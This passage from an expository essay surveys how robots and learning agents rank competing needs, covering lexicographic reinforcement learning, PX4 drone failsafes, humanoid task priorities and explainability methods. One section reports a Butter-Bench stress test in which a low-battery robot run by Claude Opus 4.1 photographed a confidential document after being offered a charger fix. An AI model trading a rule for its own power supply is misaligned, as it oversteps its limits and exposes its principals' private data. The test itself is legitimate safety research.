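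Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, turn slack into a planning procedure:

1. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, compute $Q_1(s,a)$, the expected total for the top priority if the agent serves that priority as well as it can afterwards.
2. Keep the actions whose value is within $\eta_1$ of the best.
3. Do the same for the next priority, using only the actions that are left.
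4. For the last priority, take the best remaining action.

The agent can give up $\eta_1$ at every step, so with a discount factor $\gamma$, its total loss can reach $\eta_1/(1-\gamma)$. Wray and colleagues set $\eta_1 = (1-\gamma)\delta_1$ to keep that total within $\delta_1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a total allowance of one percentage point of risk, each action may add only a hundredth of a point. Tercan and Prabhu object that so little slack usually leaves no room for the user's preferences.

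*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage instead, keeping actions that fall short of the best value by at most, say, 10% of the gap between the best and worst values. A very bad option can then make the agent less careful, even if the agent would never take it. If the rover's options carry risks of 0 to 2%, the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points. If driving straight off the cliff is also an option, the range grows to 100 points and the tolerance to 10.

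*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) shows that a priority order with slack can be written as a single reward, which is minus infinity for every action outside the slack. This is consistent with Debreu's proof, because minus infinity isn't a real number. The reward also no longer expresses a strict order, since all actions within the slack count as equally safe and all others as equally unacceptable.

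### Learning the order by trial and error

Wray and colleagues' procedure requires the probability that each action will lead to each state. Skalse and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm that learn from experience instead.

The value-based kind keeps a separate estimate of every action's value for each reward. To choose an action, the agent filters the options as in the steps above, with a tolerance $\tau$ in place of $\eta$, and picks at random from those left. Occasionally it explores by picking at random from all the actions instead. After each action it updates all its estimates.

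This converges to the strict order if $\tau$ is above 0 but smaller than any real difference between two actions' values. A positive tolerance keeps estimation errors from breaking true ties. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest real difference can't be known in advance. (The condition as printed rules out exact ties, so the second reward would never affect the choice. It presumably applies only to actions whose values differ.) With a larger $\tau$, the loss on the first reward still can't exceed $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run.

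The policy-gradient kind adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first reward until progress stops and records the level reached. Then it improves the second reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first from falling more than $\tau$ below that level. In practice it learns all the rewards at once, with slower learning rates for lower priorities. The weight on reward $i$ in each update is

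$$c_i = \beta_i + \lambda_i \sum_{j>i} \beta_j,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the learning rate for reward $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its multiplier. So the agent learns a strict order by following a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The value-based agent was the safest one tested, but it earned no reward. Every route to the goal probably carried some risk, so the safest policy was to stay away from it. The policy-gradient agents were about as safe as two of the three methods designed for constraints, and earned more reward than either.

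Another test, a busy road junction, was so hard that every agent crashed about as often as one acting at random, though the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but I think it would be a bad way for the rover to fail, because if it can't learn to avoid vehicles, it should stop rather than get better at driving among them.

### When a threshold tells the agent to wait

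Thresholds and slack can also fail when the top priority is to reach a goal. Tercan and Prabhu show this in a small maze, and the same problem can arise with the rover. Suppose its first priority is to reach the depot and its second is to avoid soft sand. Arriving earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.9. The depot is two steps away across the sand or four around it.

| First move | Value for reaching the depot | Crosses sand? |
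|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.9 | yes |
| Wait, then decide again | 0.81 | not yet |
| Go around | 0.729 | no |

The designer wants the rover to take the detour. But waiting has a higher value than the detour, so every threshold that permits the detour also permits waiting. The same is true of the slack that *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used in place of thresholds. Waiting is as good as the detour for avoiding sand, and still will be at the next step, so the rover has no reason to leave. If the threshold is above 0.9, no action reaches it, so the rover takes the one with the highest value and drives into the sand.

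Tercan and Prabhu suspect that earlier experiments missed this problem because their second priority was to finish quickly, which gave the agent a reason to move. Vamplew and colleagues had already found a different failure, which occurs when the agent receives rewards or penalties for the top priority along the way. The algorithm counts only future rewards and penalties and ignores those the agent has already received.

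Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly. It finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the policy change that would improve it fastest. If that change would harm a more important objective, the algorithm turns it towards a direction that improves both. A direction that does no immediate harm can still harm the more important objective over a full step, because the surface is curved, so the algorithm keeps a safety margin, measured as an angle. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar correction to language models.

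The new method worked in cases where the old one failed, but not reliably. When the top priority was avoiding bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the top priority was reaching the goal, only 4 of 10 did.

### LexiSafe

LexiSafe, Yang and colleagues' method, learns from recorded data alone, so the robot doesn't have to crash to learn. In the first phase, a network imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose long-run safety cost is lower than usual for that state. In the last phase, the same network learns to earn more reward. If there are several safety costs, each has its own phase, in order of priority.

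The last phase brings back a weight. A network that trained only on reward at this point could forget what it had learned about safety. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each recorded action by

$$\exp\big(\beta_r A^r - \lambda A^c\big),$$

where $A^r$ and $A^c$ are the action's extra reward and extra cost compared with what is usual in that state. One unit of extra cost cancels $\lambda/\beta_r$ units of extra reward. The designer can set $\lambda$ by hand or let it rise, like a Lagrange multiplier, while the cost is above its limit.

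They compared the version that has one safety cost against five other methods on 12 simulated tasks. The cost limit is 1, and the table shows results averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Approach | Tasks within the limit | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | safety phase, then reward phase | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | separate models for safety and reward | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
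| FISOR | hard constraints | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | imitates only safe recordings | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | penalises unfamiliar actions | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | reweights the recorded data | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward without breaking the cost limit on any task, but it doesn't follow a strict priority order. FISOR had a lower cost on all 12 tasks, so a designer who put safety first would choose FISOR. LexiSafe looks better only if all costs below the limit count as equal, so it is closer to a constrained method.

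Another experiment used a driving simulator with separate safety costs for crashes and speed. Yang and colleagues trained one agent to prioritize crashes and another to prioritize speed. In both cases, the prioritized cost fell first while the other stayed high, then the other cost fell, and finally the reward rose with both costs within their limits. For comparison, they trained agents on a flat objective, the reward minus a weighted sum of the two costs. They kept the weight on speed at 1 and tried weights on crashes from 10 to 5,000. None of these agents was as safe as LexiSafe, and a larger weight didn't reliably reduce violations.

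This is good evidence that training in phases works better than a fixed weighted sum on this task, but weaker evidence that the priority order itself matters. LexiSafe could adjust its weights during training and the flat agents couldn't, which alone might explain the difference. Under either order, both costs also ended within their limits. Tercan and Prabhu point out that when an agent can satisfy every constraint at once, the order among them doesn't affect which policy is best. A better test would make the two limits incompatible and check which one the agent breaks.

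### Better estimates make ties rarer

Without a tolerance, estimation errors would usually determine what the rover does. Suppose two routes have the same true collision risk of 0.1%, and the rover estimates each risk from 10,000 simulated drives. It will see about ten collisions on each route, but the two counts will match only about 9% of the time. The rest of the time, chance determines which route looks safer, and battery level has no effect on the choice. Running more simulations makes matches even rarer. With a million drives per route, the counts match less than 1% of the time.

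Tiny but real differences do the same harm. The rover, for example, stayed in the shade to avoid a slight risk on the ledge. Wray and colleagues call a strict order too rigid because it rules out taking even a minimal risk for a large saving.

The problem is milder when some good option carries no risk. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a path that could cut through an unsafe region. A strict order sends the agent around the region, and so does a constraint with a limit of zero. The only drawback is the extra distance. But a rover near a busy road may have no option with zero risk, and it then has to accept any loss on its lower-priority goals for the smallest reduction in risk.

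The philosopher Michael Huemer describes a similar difficulty for moral theories in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010). An absolute prohibition hardly ever matters if it applies only when harm is certain, and it becomes absurdly demanding if it applies to any chance of harm. Setting a threshold probability of harm avoids both problems, but then two actions can each be permissible even though doing both is not.

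### Two crossings at 0.8%

Suppose the rover must cross a busy road to reach the sun, and could then cross a second road to reach a good rock. Each crossing has a 0.8% chance of hitting a vehicle, parking has none, and the designer ignores risks below 1%. Each crossing passes on its own. Together they carry a risk of

$$1 - 0.992^2 \approx 1.6\%,$$

so the same trip fails if the rover judges it as one action.

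Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this argument against absolutist ethics in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be innocent. Suppose an absolute ban on killing the innocent lets you shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold. If two skiers threaten separate groups, and the chance that each is innocent is just below the threshold, you may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold.

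The problem is worse in software, because the designer chooses how long an action lasts. A ten-second crossing with a 5% risk fails the 1% test if it counts as a single action. If the rover instead makes ten decisions a second and tests only the risk of the next tenth of a second, the same crossing becomes 100 actions that each carry a risk of about 0.05% and pass the test.

Learning agents look further ahead than that, but this doesn't solve the problem. In Wray and colleagues' procedure, the safety value of an action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. The first crossing therefore counts as 0.8%, as if the rover will then stay put. Once it is across, the second crossing also counts as 0.8%, and the rover takes it. Some of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms instead estimate values from what the agent actually does. Because the rover will cross again, the first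 crossing then counts as 1.6%, and the rover refuses even the single crossing that the limit allows.

Judging a route by its worst moment avoids the inconsistency but ignores how risk accumulates. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) ranks routes first by their largest single penalty. This suits a measure such as the steepest slope the rover has to climb. Applied to collisions, it would rate a hundred crossings as no worse than one, even though the hundred together carry a 55% chance of at least one collision.

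Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend absolute priorities against Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*. They argue that such constraints protect individuals, so the threshold should apply to the risk to each person separately. If the two crossings endanger different drivers, each driver faces a risk of 0.8% and both crossings are acceptable. If they endanger the same driver, the risks add up. The verdict then doesn't depend on how the designer divides the trip into actions. But this rule would also let the rover expose 1,000 different drivers to a risk of 0.8% each, which would cause about eight collisions on average.

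Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities with ordinary expected utility theory. One way is to cap the total value of lesser goods. If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000, and rock samples can never be worth more than 10 in total, no number of samples justifies a guaranteed collision. A collision risk below 1% can still be worth taking for enough samples. The priority therefore holds when harm is guaranteed but not when the risk is small, and nearly all of a rover's decisions involve small risks.

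### Which repairs bring exchange rates back?

The table applies each repair to the two crossings.

| Repair | Are both crossings allowed? | How risk trades against other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1% per action | yes | costs nothing up to 1%, forbidden above |
| Slack of 1 point per action | yes | the same, measured from the safest option |
| Limit of 1% per driver | yes, if the drivers differ | costs nothing up to 1% per driver |
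| Budget of 1% per mission | only one | at a rate that depends on the budget left |
| Ceiling on lesser goods | if the gain is large enough | at a rate the designer sets |
| Priority only in an emergency zone | depends on the rule outside the zone | none inside, possibly a rate outside |

Thresholds and slack avoid a steady exchange rate, but they produce strange trade-offs. The rover will accept an extra 0.9 points of risk for one more watt-hour, then refuse another 0.2 points even to save its battery. Slack also makes the choice depend on options the rover doesn't take. Suppose the slack is 0.5 points, and the rover can drive to a bright slope at a risk of 1% or a dim one at 0.6%. It picks the bright slope. If it can also stay parked at a risk of 0.3%, the bright slope is now 0.7 points above the safest option, so the rover picks the dim slope.

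A risk budget for the whole mission handles the crossings best. The first crossing uses 0.8 points and leaves 0.2, so the rover can't make the second, however finely the designer divides the actions. The agent has to keep track of how much of the budget it has used, which the thresholded algorithms fail to do. But a limited budget also creates an exchange rate between risk and gain. If the budget allows only one crossing, the rover has to compare what each would gain per point of risk, and a Lagrange multiplier quantifies that comparison. The designer also has to decide what counts as a mission, since splitting one mission into two doubles the total risk allowed. And if parking near the road carries some risk, the rover can use up its budget while parked.

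A designer can limit strict priority to an emergency zone, the states where it matters most. Wray and colleagues let the order of priorities depend on the state. In their example, the car puts roads where it can drive itself first when the driver is tired, with no slack, but puts travel time first when the driver is alert, and may then allow some slack. The rover could likewise put safety first within a metre of a drop or a vehicle and use a weighted sum elsewhere. The designer would then need to choose weights for everything outside the zone, including the risk of entering it.

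The plans for different zones can also work against each other. Wray and colleagues prove that their solution is a Nash equilibrium between zones, so no zone's plan can be improved while the others stay the same. Changing two plans together might still help. Their proof that the algorithm settles on a solution depends on an assumption about which zone's values settle first.

A priority order can also apply to limits instead of quantities. Tercan and Prabhu describe a way to do this with ordinary constrained learning. The designer starts with the most important limit and adds the others in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. For the rover, the list might be a collision budget for the mission, then a minimum charge, then a minimum coolant level. If a dust storm prevents the rover from meeting all three, it gives up the coolant limit first. When it can meet all of them, the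 order has no effect, so the rover no longer lets its battery die for a tiny reduction in collision risk.

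## How do working robots choose between simultaneous alarms?

The drone autopilot PX4 ranks emergency actions by severity instead of ranking the alarms themselves. The operator assigns an action to each alarm, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether a low battery matters more than a lost radio link.

| Severity | Action | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | carries on |
| 2 | Warning | sends the operator a message |
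| 3 | Hold | hovers, or circles if it flies on wings |
| 4 | Return | flies home |
| 5 | Land | lands where it is |
| 6 | Disarm | stops its motors at once |
| 7 | Flight termination | shuts down its controllers and, if it has a parachute, can release it |

When several alarms are active, the drone takes the most severe of their assigned actions. For example, if the operator has chosen Return for loss of radio control and Land for loss of the ground station link, a drone that loses both will land where it is. This is the maximum rule applied to actions. It needs only one ordinal scale with seven levels, so nobody has to convert battery charge and radio loss into a common unit.

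Because the rule takes a maximum, mild alarms don't add up. A low-battery warning and a high-wind warning together still produce only warnings, even though a drone low on charge may not make it home against the wind. The most drastic action also isn't always the safest. If the operator chose Land for one of the active alarms, a drone over a lake comes down in the water, even if it has plenty of charge and would be safer returning home.

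For most alarms, PX4 first holds the drone in place for a set number of seconds so that the operator can notice the problem and take over. When the radio control link is lost, there are two delays. The first lasts until the autopilot registers the loss, and it has to be short because the drone keeps flying with the last stick position it received. The second is the hover, which can be longer because waiting in place has little downside except using charge. A longer hover helps on long-range flights where the link drops out briefly. The rover can also wait, with even less downside, because it can usually just stop.

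In older versions of PX4, a drone's response to two alarms depended on which came first. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, in the documentation for versions 1.12 and 1.13, describes a drone that is already responding to one alarm as ignoring the action assigned to a second. Separate code, some of it specific to the type of vehicle, chose the response instead and might switch the drone to manual control. Operators therefore couldn't tell from their settings how the drone would respond to two alarms together. The documentation's example is a low battery on a drone that is flying home because it has lost its radio control, when manual control can't be relied on. By version 1.14, PX4 had adopted the rule of taking the more severe action.

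### When one alarm disables the response to another

If a drone loses its position estimate while flying by itself, the PX4 autopilot tries Return, then Land, then Descend. Return, which flies the drone home, needs a valid global position and a home position. Land needs only a local position estimate, and Descend needs no position at all.

A user of ArduPilot, another autopilot program, describes what can happen without such a fallback in the forum post *Multiple Failsafe Events / Hierarchy*. The user's plane would stay in automatic mode and jump to a different point in its mission if it lost satellite positioning, and fly home if it lost radio control for long enough. But the second response could overwrite the first, so a plane that lost both would try to fly home without satellite positioning to guide it. The user had set up the positioning response in one part of ArduPilot and the other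 responses in another, and asked whether the two parts didn't work well together.

Ranking the actions by severity wouldn't have helped, because flying home is more drastic than continuing with a changed mission, so the plane would still have flown home. The user wanted the plane to ignore all other alarms once it was responding to the loss of positioning. That would have prevented the flight home without positioning, but it would also have made the plane ignore a low battery. A better rule would exclude every action made impossible by the faults behind the active alarms, then choose among the rest.

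The same rule works for the rover. Suppose its supplies alarm would send it to the depot, twelve hours away, and its battery alarm would send it to the sunny slope, ten minutes away. Going to the depot interrupts the drilling for longer, so it counts as the more severe action. But the rover has only six hours of charge, so if it took the more severe action, it would run out of power halfway. The rule first excludes trips the rover can't finish, so it goes to the slope. Once it has charged, it can reach the depot, and it goes there next because the supplies alarm is still active.

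A response can also set off a new alarm. Some drones take off on rotors and then fly on wings. If one can no longer fly on its wings, PX4 switches it back to rotors, but only below a set height, because a long descent on rotors can drain the battery and cause a crash. The drone also has much less range on rotors, so a charge that was ample before the switch may no longer be enough to get home.

PX4 has more than a dozen kinds of failsafe, and even a dozen yes-or-no alarms can combine in 4,096 ways, too many to check by hand. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, which runs the same code as the drone, lets an operator set up a combination in a web browser and see which action the autopilot would choose. The simulation tests only the choice of action, so the operator still has to judge whether that action would work.

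### Task priorities in humanoid robots

The rover can drive to only one place at a time, but a humanoid robot can often do several tasks at once because it has more joints than any single task requires. It can lean away from an obstacle while keeping its balance and holding a cup still. Its controller has to resolve conflicts between these tasks every time it computes how the joints should move, and engineers program it to do so with either strict priorities or weights.

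With strict priorities, the controller first finds all the motions that do the top task equally well. From those, it picks the ones that do the second task best, and so on down the list, so lower tasks can use only motions that don't disturb the higher ones. With weights, the controller minimises a weighted sum of all the errors.

Imagine a robot arm made of two telescopic sections, one on top of the other. Its main task is to hold its hand at a height of 1 metre. Its lesser task is to keep each section extended by 0.8 metres, where it works best. With strict priorities, each section extends by 0.5 metres and the hand is exactly at 1 metre. With a weight $w$ on the main task, the controller chooses the extensions $x_1$ and $x_2$ that minimise

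$$w(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2 + (x_1 - 0.8)^2 + (x_2 - 0.8)^2.$$

The hand then ends up $0.6/(2w+1)$ metres too high. This error is 20 centimetres for $w = 1$, about 3 centimetres for $w = 10$ and about 3 millimetres for $w = 100$, and no finite weight reduces it to 0.

A strict order works better here than it did for the rover's collision risks, because exact ties are common. All pairs of extensions that add up to 1 metre are equally good for the main task, so the choice between pairs depends on the lesser task.

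*Recursive Hierarchical Projection for Whole-Body Control with Task Priority Transition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares strict priorities with a method that blends all the tasks in one optimisation. The test used a simulated humanoid upper body with three joints in the waist and seven in each arm. An obstacle moved towards the robot's elbow while the robot tried to keep its left hand in place. The hand's position was off by at most 0.34 millimetres with strict priorities and by up to 12.7 millimetres with the blended method. Avoiding the obstacle was the lowest of the four priorities, but the strict controller still kept the arm more than 6 centimetres away from it by bending the waist and raising the elbow. The blended method isn't a plain weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show how well carefully tuned weights would have done.

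Strict priorities can fail badly when the robot can't satisfy all of them. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) describes controllers that solve one optimisation problem per priority level. If one level has no solution, the controller stops there and drops all the lower tasks. A rover that ranked damage above battery in this way would stop managing its battery as soon as it couldn't meet a limit on damage. Strict controllers can also produce large, unstable movements near certain postures.

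Dafarra (2020), in *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion*, points out that weighted controllers are more likely to find a solution. Weighing all the tasks together also discourages motions that suit one task but are inefficient for the rest. However, the other tasks disturb even the most important one. The 2025 survey adds that weights are laborious to tune when there are many tasks, and that tuning can lead to instability.

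Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*, note that control commands can also jump when a robot switches from one strict order of priorities to another during a movement. Weights can change gradually, but they don't guarantee that the robot will fulfil any particular task. Han and colleagues avoid the jump by blending one strict order into the next, though neither order holds strictly during the transition. In their second simulation, the robot gradually stops holding its hand in place as the obstacle moves from 20 centimetres away to 5.

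Many designers combine strict priorities with weights. Garofalo (2024), in *Compliant Hierarchical Control for Arbitrary Equality and Inequality Tasks*, uses strict priorities between levels and weights within each level. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, recommend that weighted controllers enforce critical safety requirements as hard constraints or protect them with explicit checks. But mixed methods don't always keep the strengths of both approaches. *Computationally-Robust and Efficient Prioritized Whole-Body Controller with Contact Constraints* (2018) describes an earlier one that didn't guarantee a strict order and could still have no solution when the motors reached their limits.

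### Switching back and forth

A robot that keeps switching between two needs may satisfy neither. Suppose the rover goes to charge when its battery alarm reaches 0.7 and returns to drilling as soon as the alarm falls below 0.7. It leaves the charger with the alarm just under 0.7, and the drilling site is ten minutes away. The alarm reaches 0.7 again almost at once, so the rover turns back and never drills.

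The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to start a response and a different one to end it. If the rover keeps charging until the alarm falls to 0.3, and solar power can clear a full alarm in five hours, each charge takes about two hours. If the rover uses a full battery per day, as usual, it can then drill for more than nine hours before it has to charge again.

When two alarms compete, the rover can use a margin in the same way. Suppose the battery and supplies alarms are both at 0.6, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the rover always responds to the higher reading, each new pair of readings has a 50% chance of making it switch. If it switches only when the other alarm is at least 0.05 higher, the chance falls to about 0.02%, or one false switch about every three and a half days with one pair of readings a minute.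 However, the rover may keep serving the slightly less urgent need. The hungry and thirsty mice studied by Richman and colleagues showed similar persistence.

A robot can also wait to respond until an alarm has lasted a minimum time. When two satellite receivers disagree about a drone's position in flight, PX4 reacts only if the disagreement lasts two seconds. For an unexpected tilt, the default is one second. These delays filter out brief errors, but they suit slow alarms better than fast ones. For the rover's safety alarm, a two-second wait could use up most of the warning time.

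Some alarms should stay on once raised, even if the readings improve. If PX4 detects a failed motor from its electric current, it keeps the alarm on until the drone disarms, because the response may stop the motor and make it look healthy again. A drone that has started to return or land because of a satellite receiver fault also continues even if the fault clears, just as it does after a distance-aware return has begun. If the fault clears during the initial hold, the drone resumes its mission, so a short false alarm does little harm.

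Chiu and colleagues' delivery rover turned back whenever it gained ground on the drone, so it needed an alarm that stayed on. Keeping the alarm on for another 30 seconds might have helped, but a small margin wouldn't have, because two of the rover's cues fell to 0. But an alarm that stays on also prolongs every false alarm, so the designer has to decide what should clear it. That could be a charge level for the rover's battery or an inspection for a motor.

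Humanoid robots have similar trouble when they switch between whole controllers. *BAT* (2026) notes that picking the controller with the highest estimated value becomes unstable when the boundaries between tasks are unclear. A switch can also disturb the robot's movement. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), robots combined several skills to rearrange boxes, and an abrupt switch between low-level controllers could disturb a box just before the robot placed it. Replacing each abrupt switch with a gradual change over ten steps didn't fully solve the problem, and one version of the system still completed only 47% of 100 tasks.

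### Language models with a low battery

In some robots, a language model makes the high-level decisions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small wheeled robot. The model picked one action at a time, such as driving, taking a photo, checking the battery or docking at the charger. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. All these runs started with enough charge, so the scores don't measure how well the models handle a low battery.

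In a separate test, Sharrock and colleagues did put the models under that pressure. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model did something undesirable. In one case, they asked for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, while GPT-5 was more cautious. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, so the result doesn't show that the low battery caused it to break a rule. To isolate the battery's effect, they would need to repeat the request with the robot fully charged.

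eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* describes an incident in which a robot run by Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low on power and couldn't dock. After several failed attempts, the model's log included "SYSTEM MELTDOWN" and "INITIATE ROBOT EXORCISM PROTOCOL!". These lines are weak evidence about how the model chooses between needs, because a model can write dramatic text and still act sensibly. But the incident does show why a robot needs a fallback for when charging fails. It could stop driving, switch off its camera and call for help.

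Sharrock and colleagues found a clearer safety problem by accident. At first, the model tried to drive the robot down stairs. After they told it that it was controlling a wheeled robot, it began to avoid stairs, but it often couldn't distinguish them from ramps. When it tried to warn people about some stairs by moving closer to take a picture, it drove the robot off the edge. The robot's response to the danger depended on an ability it lacked, as did the response of the plane that would have flown home without positioning.

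Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the 40% score is out of date. Even with a better model, a designer can keep the emergency responses in separate code. Whatever the language model outputs, that code could stop the robot at an edge or send it to charge while it still has enough power to reach the dock.

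## Can an operator tell from the score what is wrong?

Emergency code can stop the rover at an edge, but an operator still has to find out what is wrong before deciding what the rover does next. They usually can't work this out from the urgency score alone. Suppose the rover spends six hours crossing a sunny boulder field. Its solar panels supply more charge than the motors use, but the wheels keep hitting rocks. The supplies alarm stays at 0.2 and the safety alarm at 0.1.

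| Time | Battery | Damage | Average of all four | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 10:00 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 12:00 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 14:00 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.7 |

By 14:00 the rover has permanently lost 35% of its driving force, but the average hasn't changed. The maximum falls and rises again, but an operator watching it can't tell that damage has replaced the battery as the main problem.

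Ramesh and colleagues could explain the dips in their real robot's health score only because they had set up the course themselves. In some runs, the score dipped while the robot slowed down to plan a way around obstacles, and the robot needed no help. In others, the score dropped sharply when the robot reached a high-friction mat, which sometimes ended the run. An operator with only the score would have seen a drop in both cases.

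### Tracing a score back to the alarms

If the rover logs its alarms, an engineer can work out how much each one contributed to the score. When the score is a sum, the simplest way is to divide each term by the total. In state C, where the battery alarm reads 0.9 and the other three read 0.1 each, the battery's share is 0.9/1.2, or 75%. If the score is the sum of squares, the share is 0.81/0.84, or 96%, even though the rover is in the same condition. The percentages therefore depend on the formula as well as the rover's condition.

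A score that takes the maximum of the alarms can't be split into each alarm's contribution, as a sum can. The engineer can instead set one alarm to 0 and see how far the score falls. This test fails when another alarm alone would keep the score just as high. If battery and damage are both at 0.9, setting either one to 0 leaves the maximum at 0.9, so neither seems to matter.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem. The engineer starts with every alarm at 0, switches the alarms to their actual readings one at a time, and records how much each one raises the score. The Shapley value of alarm $i$ is its average rise over all possible orders:

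$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[f(\text{alarms before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{alarms before } i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the aggregation rule and $n$ the number of alarms. If battery and damage both read 0.9 and the rest read 0, whichever comes first raises the maximum by 0.9 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.45. The values always add up to the score, provided the score is 0 when every alarm is.

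The table shows how much of the score for state C each method attributes to the battery.

| Rule | Fall when the battery alarm is set to 0 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 75% | 75% |
| Sum of squares | 96% | 96% |
| Euclidean norm | 81% | 88% |
| Maximum | 89% | 92% |

The norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so the two always rank states in the same order of urgency, but they lead to different explanations.

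The explanation also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a rover with no alarms, damage accounts for 58% of the average at 14:00 and the battery for 17%. If the baseline is 8:00, damage has added 0.15 and the battery has subtracted 0.15. These changes cancel out, so an operator can't see them in the score alone. But a comparison with yesterday would leave out a wheel that broke last month, so an operator needs both kinds of comparison.

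None of these methods finds the cause of a problem. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values for learned models. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a 2026 review of heart damage from cancer drugs, warns that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but doesn't necessarily cause the outcome. If a dragging wheel drains the rover's battery, these methods attribute most of the score to the battery, although the fault is in the wheel.

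The log can also miss a fault. Swinton and colleagues gave their simulated rover a gyroscope error of 10 degrees. The rover's health fell, then recovered once the steering compensated, though the gyroscope was still wrong. Their four indicators measure acceleration, progress, turning and motor voltage, so a log of all four would also have looked normal after the recovery.

### Which need decided the action?

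An operator may also want to know why the rover chose one route over another. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to answer this. The agent still maximises one total reward, but it learns a separate value $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type of reward $c$. To explain why it preferred action $a_1$ to $a_2$, it shows the differences

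$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

as a bar chart with one bar per type.

In an earlier example, the rover added up its learners' votes and took a shortcut along a drop (total 14) instead of driving to a bright slope (total 10). The bars would show +9 for supplies, −1 for battery and −4 for safety. The operator can see at once that the rover accepted danger to get coolant.

With a dozen bars, the chart becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by keeping only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages add up to 5, so the advantage in supplies alone outweighs them. They then add the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each of those advantages is necessary, here only safety. The short explanation is "supplies outweighed safety", and the operator can ignore the battery.

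The bars are accurate only if each value is based on what the whole agent will do. When separate learners each assume that the agent will take the action they rate highest, the agent can deadlock, like the rover that waited forever at a fork, and the explanations are wrong as well. In a small grid world, such an agent stood one square from a treasure and kept pushing against a wall. Its separate values showed that the gold learner was predicting some later gold, which the agent could collect only if it didn't end the run by taking the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by updating every value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest *total*. They prove that the separate values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table.

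They also found problems in agents that performed well. To speed up learning in a simulated moon landing, the designers had added small rewards for approaching the pad and slowing down. Near the ground, these rewards determined almost every action, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. The agent landed safely, so the problem did not show in its score.

If a programmer has already merged the rewards, software may be able to separate them again. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a reward function so that it returns each component separately. A designer can check that the components add up to the original reward in every logged state, but this doesn't show that they are named correctly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by when the agent expects it, so an operator could see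 whether the agent expects the danger on the shortcut in the next minute or in three hours.

### Do people understand the explanations?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. They predicted each of 14 moves, then saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw reward bars for six types of reward, maps of which parts of the game most affected the agent's values, both, or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

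Participants who saw both reward bars and maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw the bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of the maps was less certain (p = 0.086). The bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent, which greatly overestimated how much it would harm its allies in future because it had learned its values while still making random moves. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

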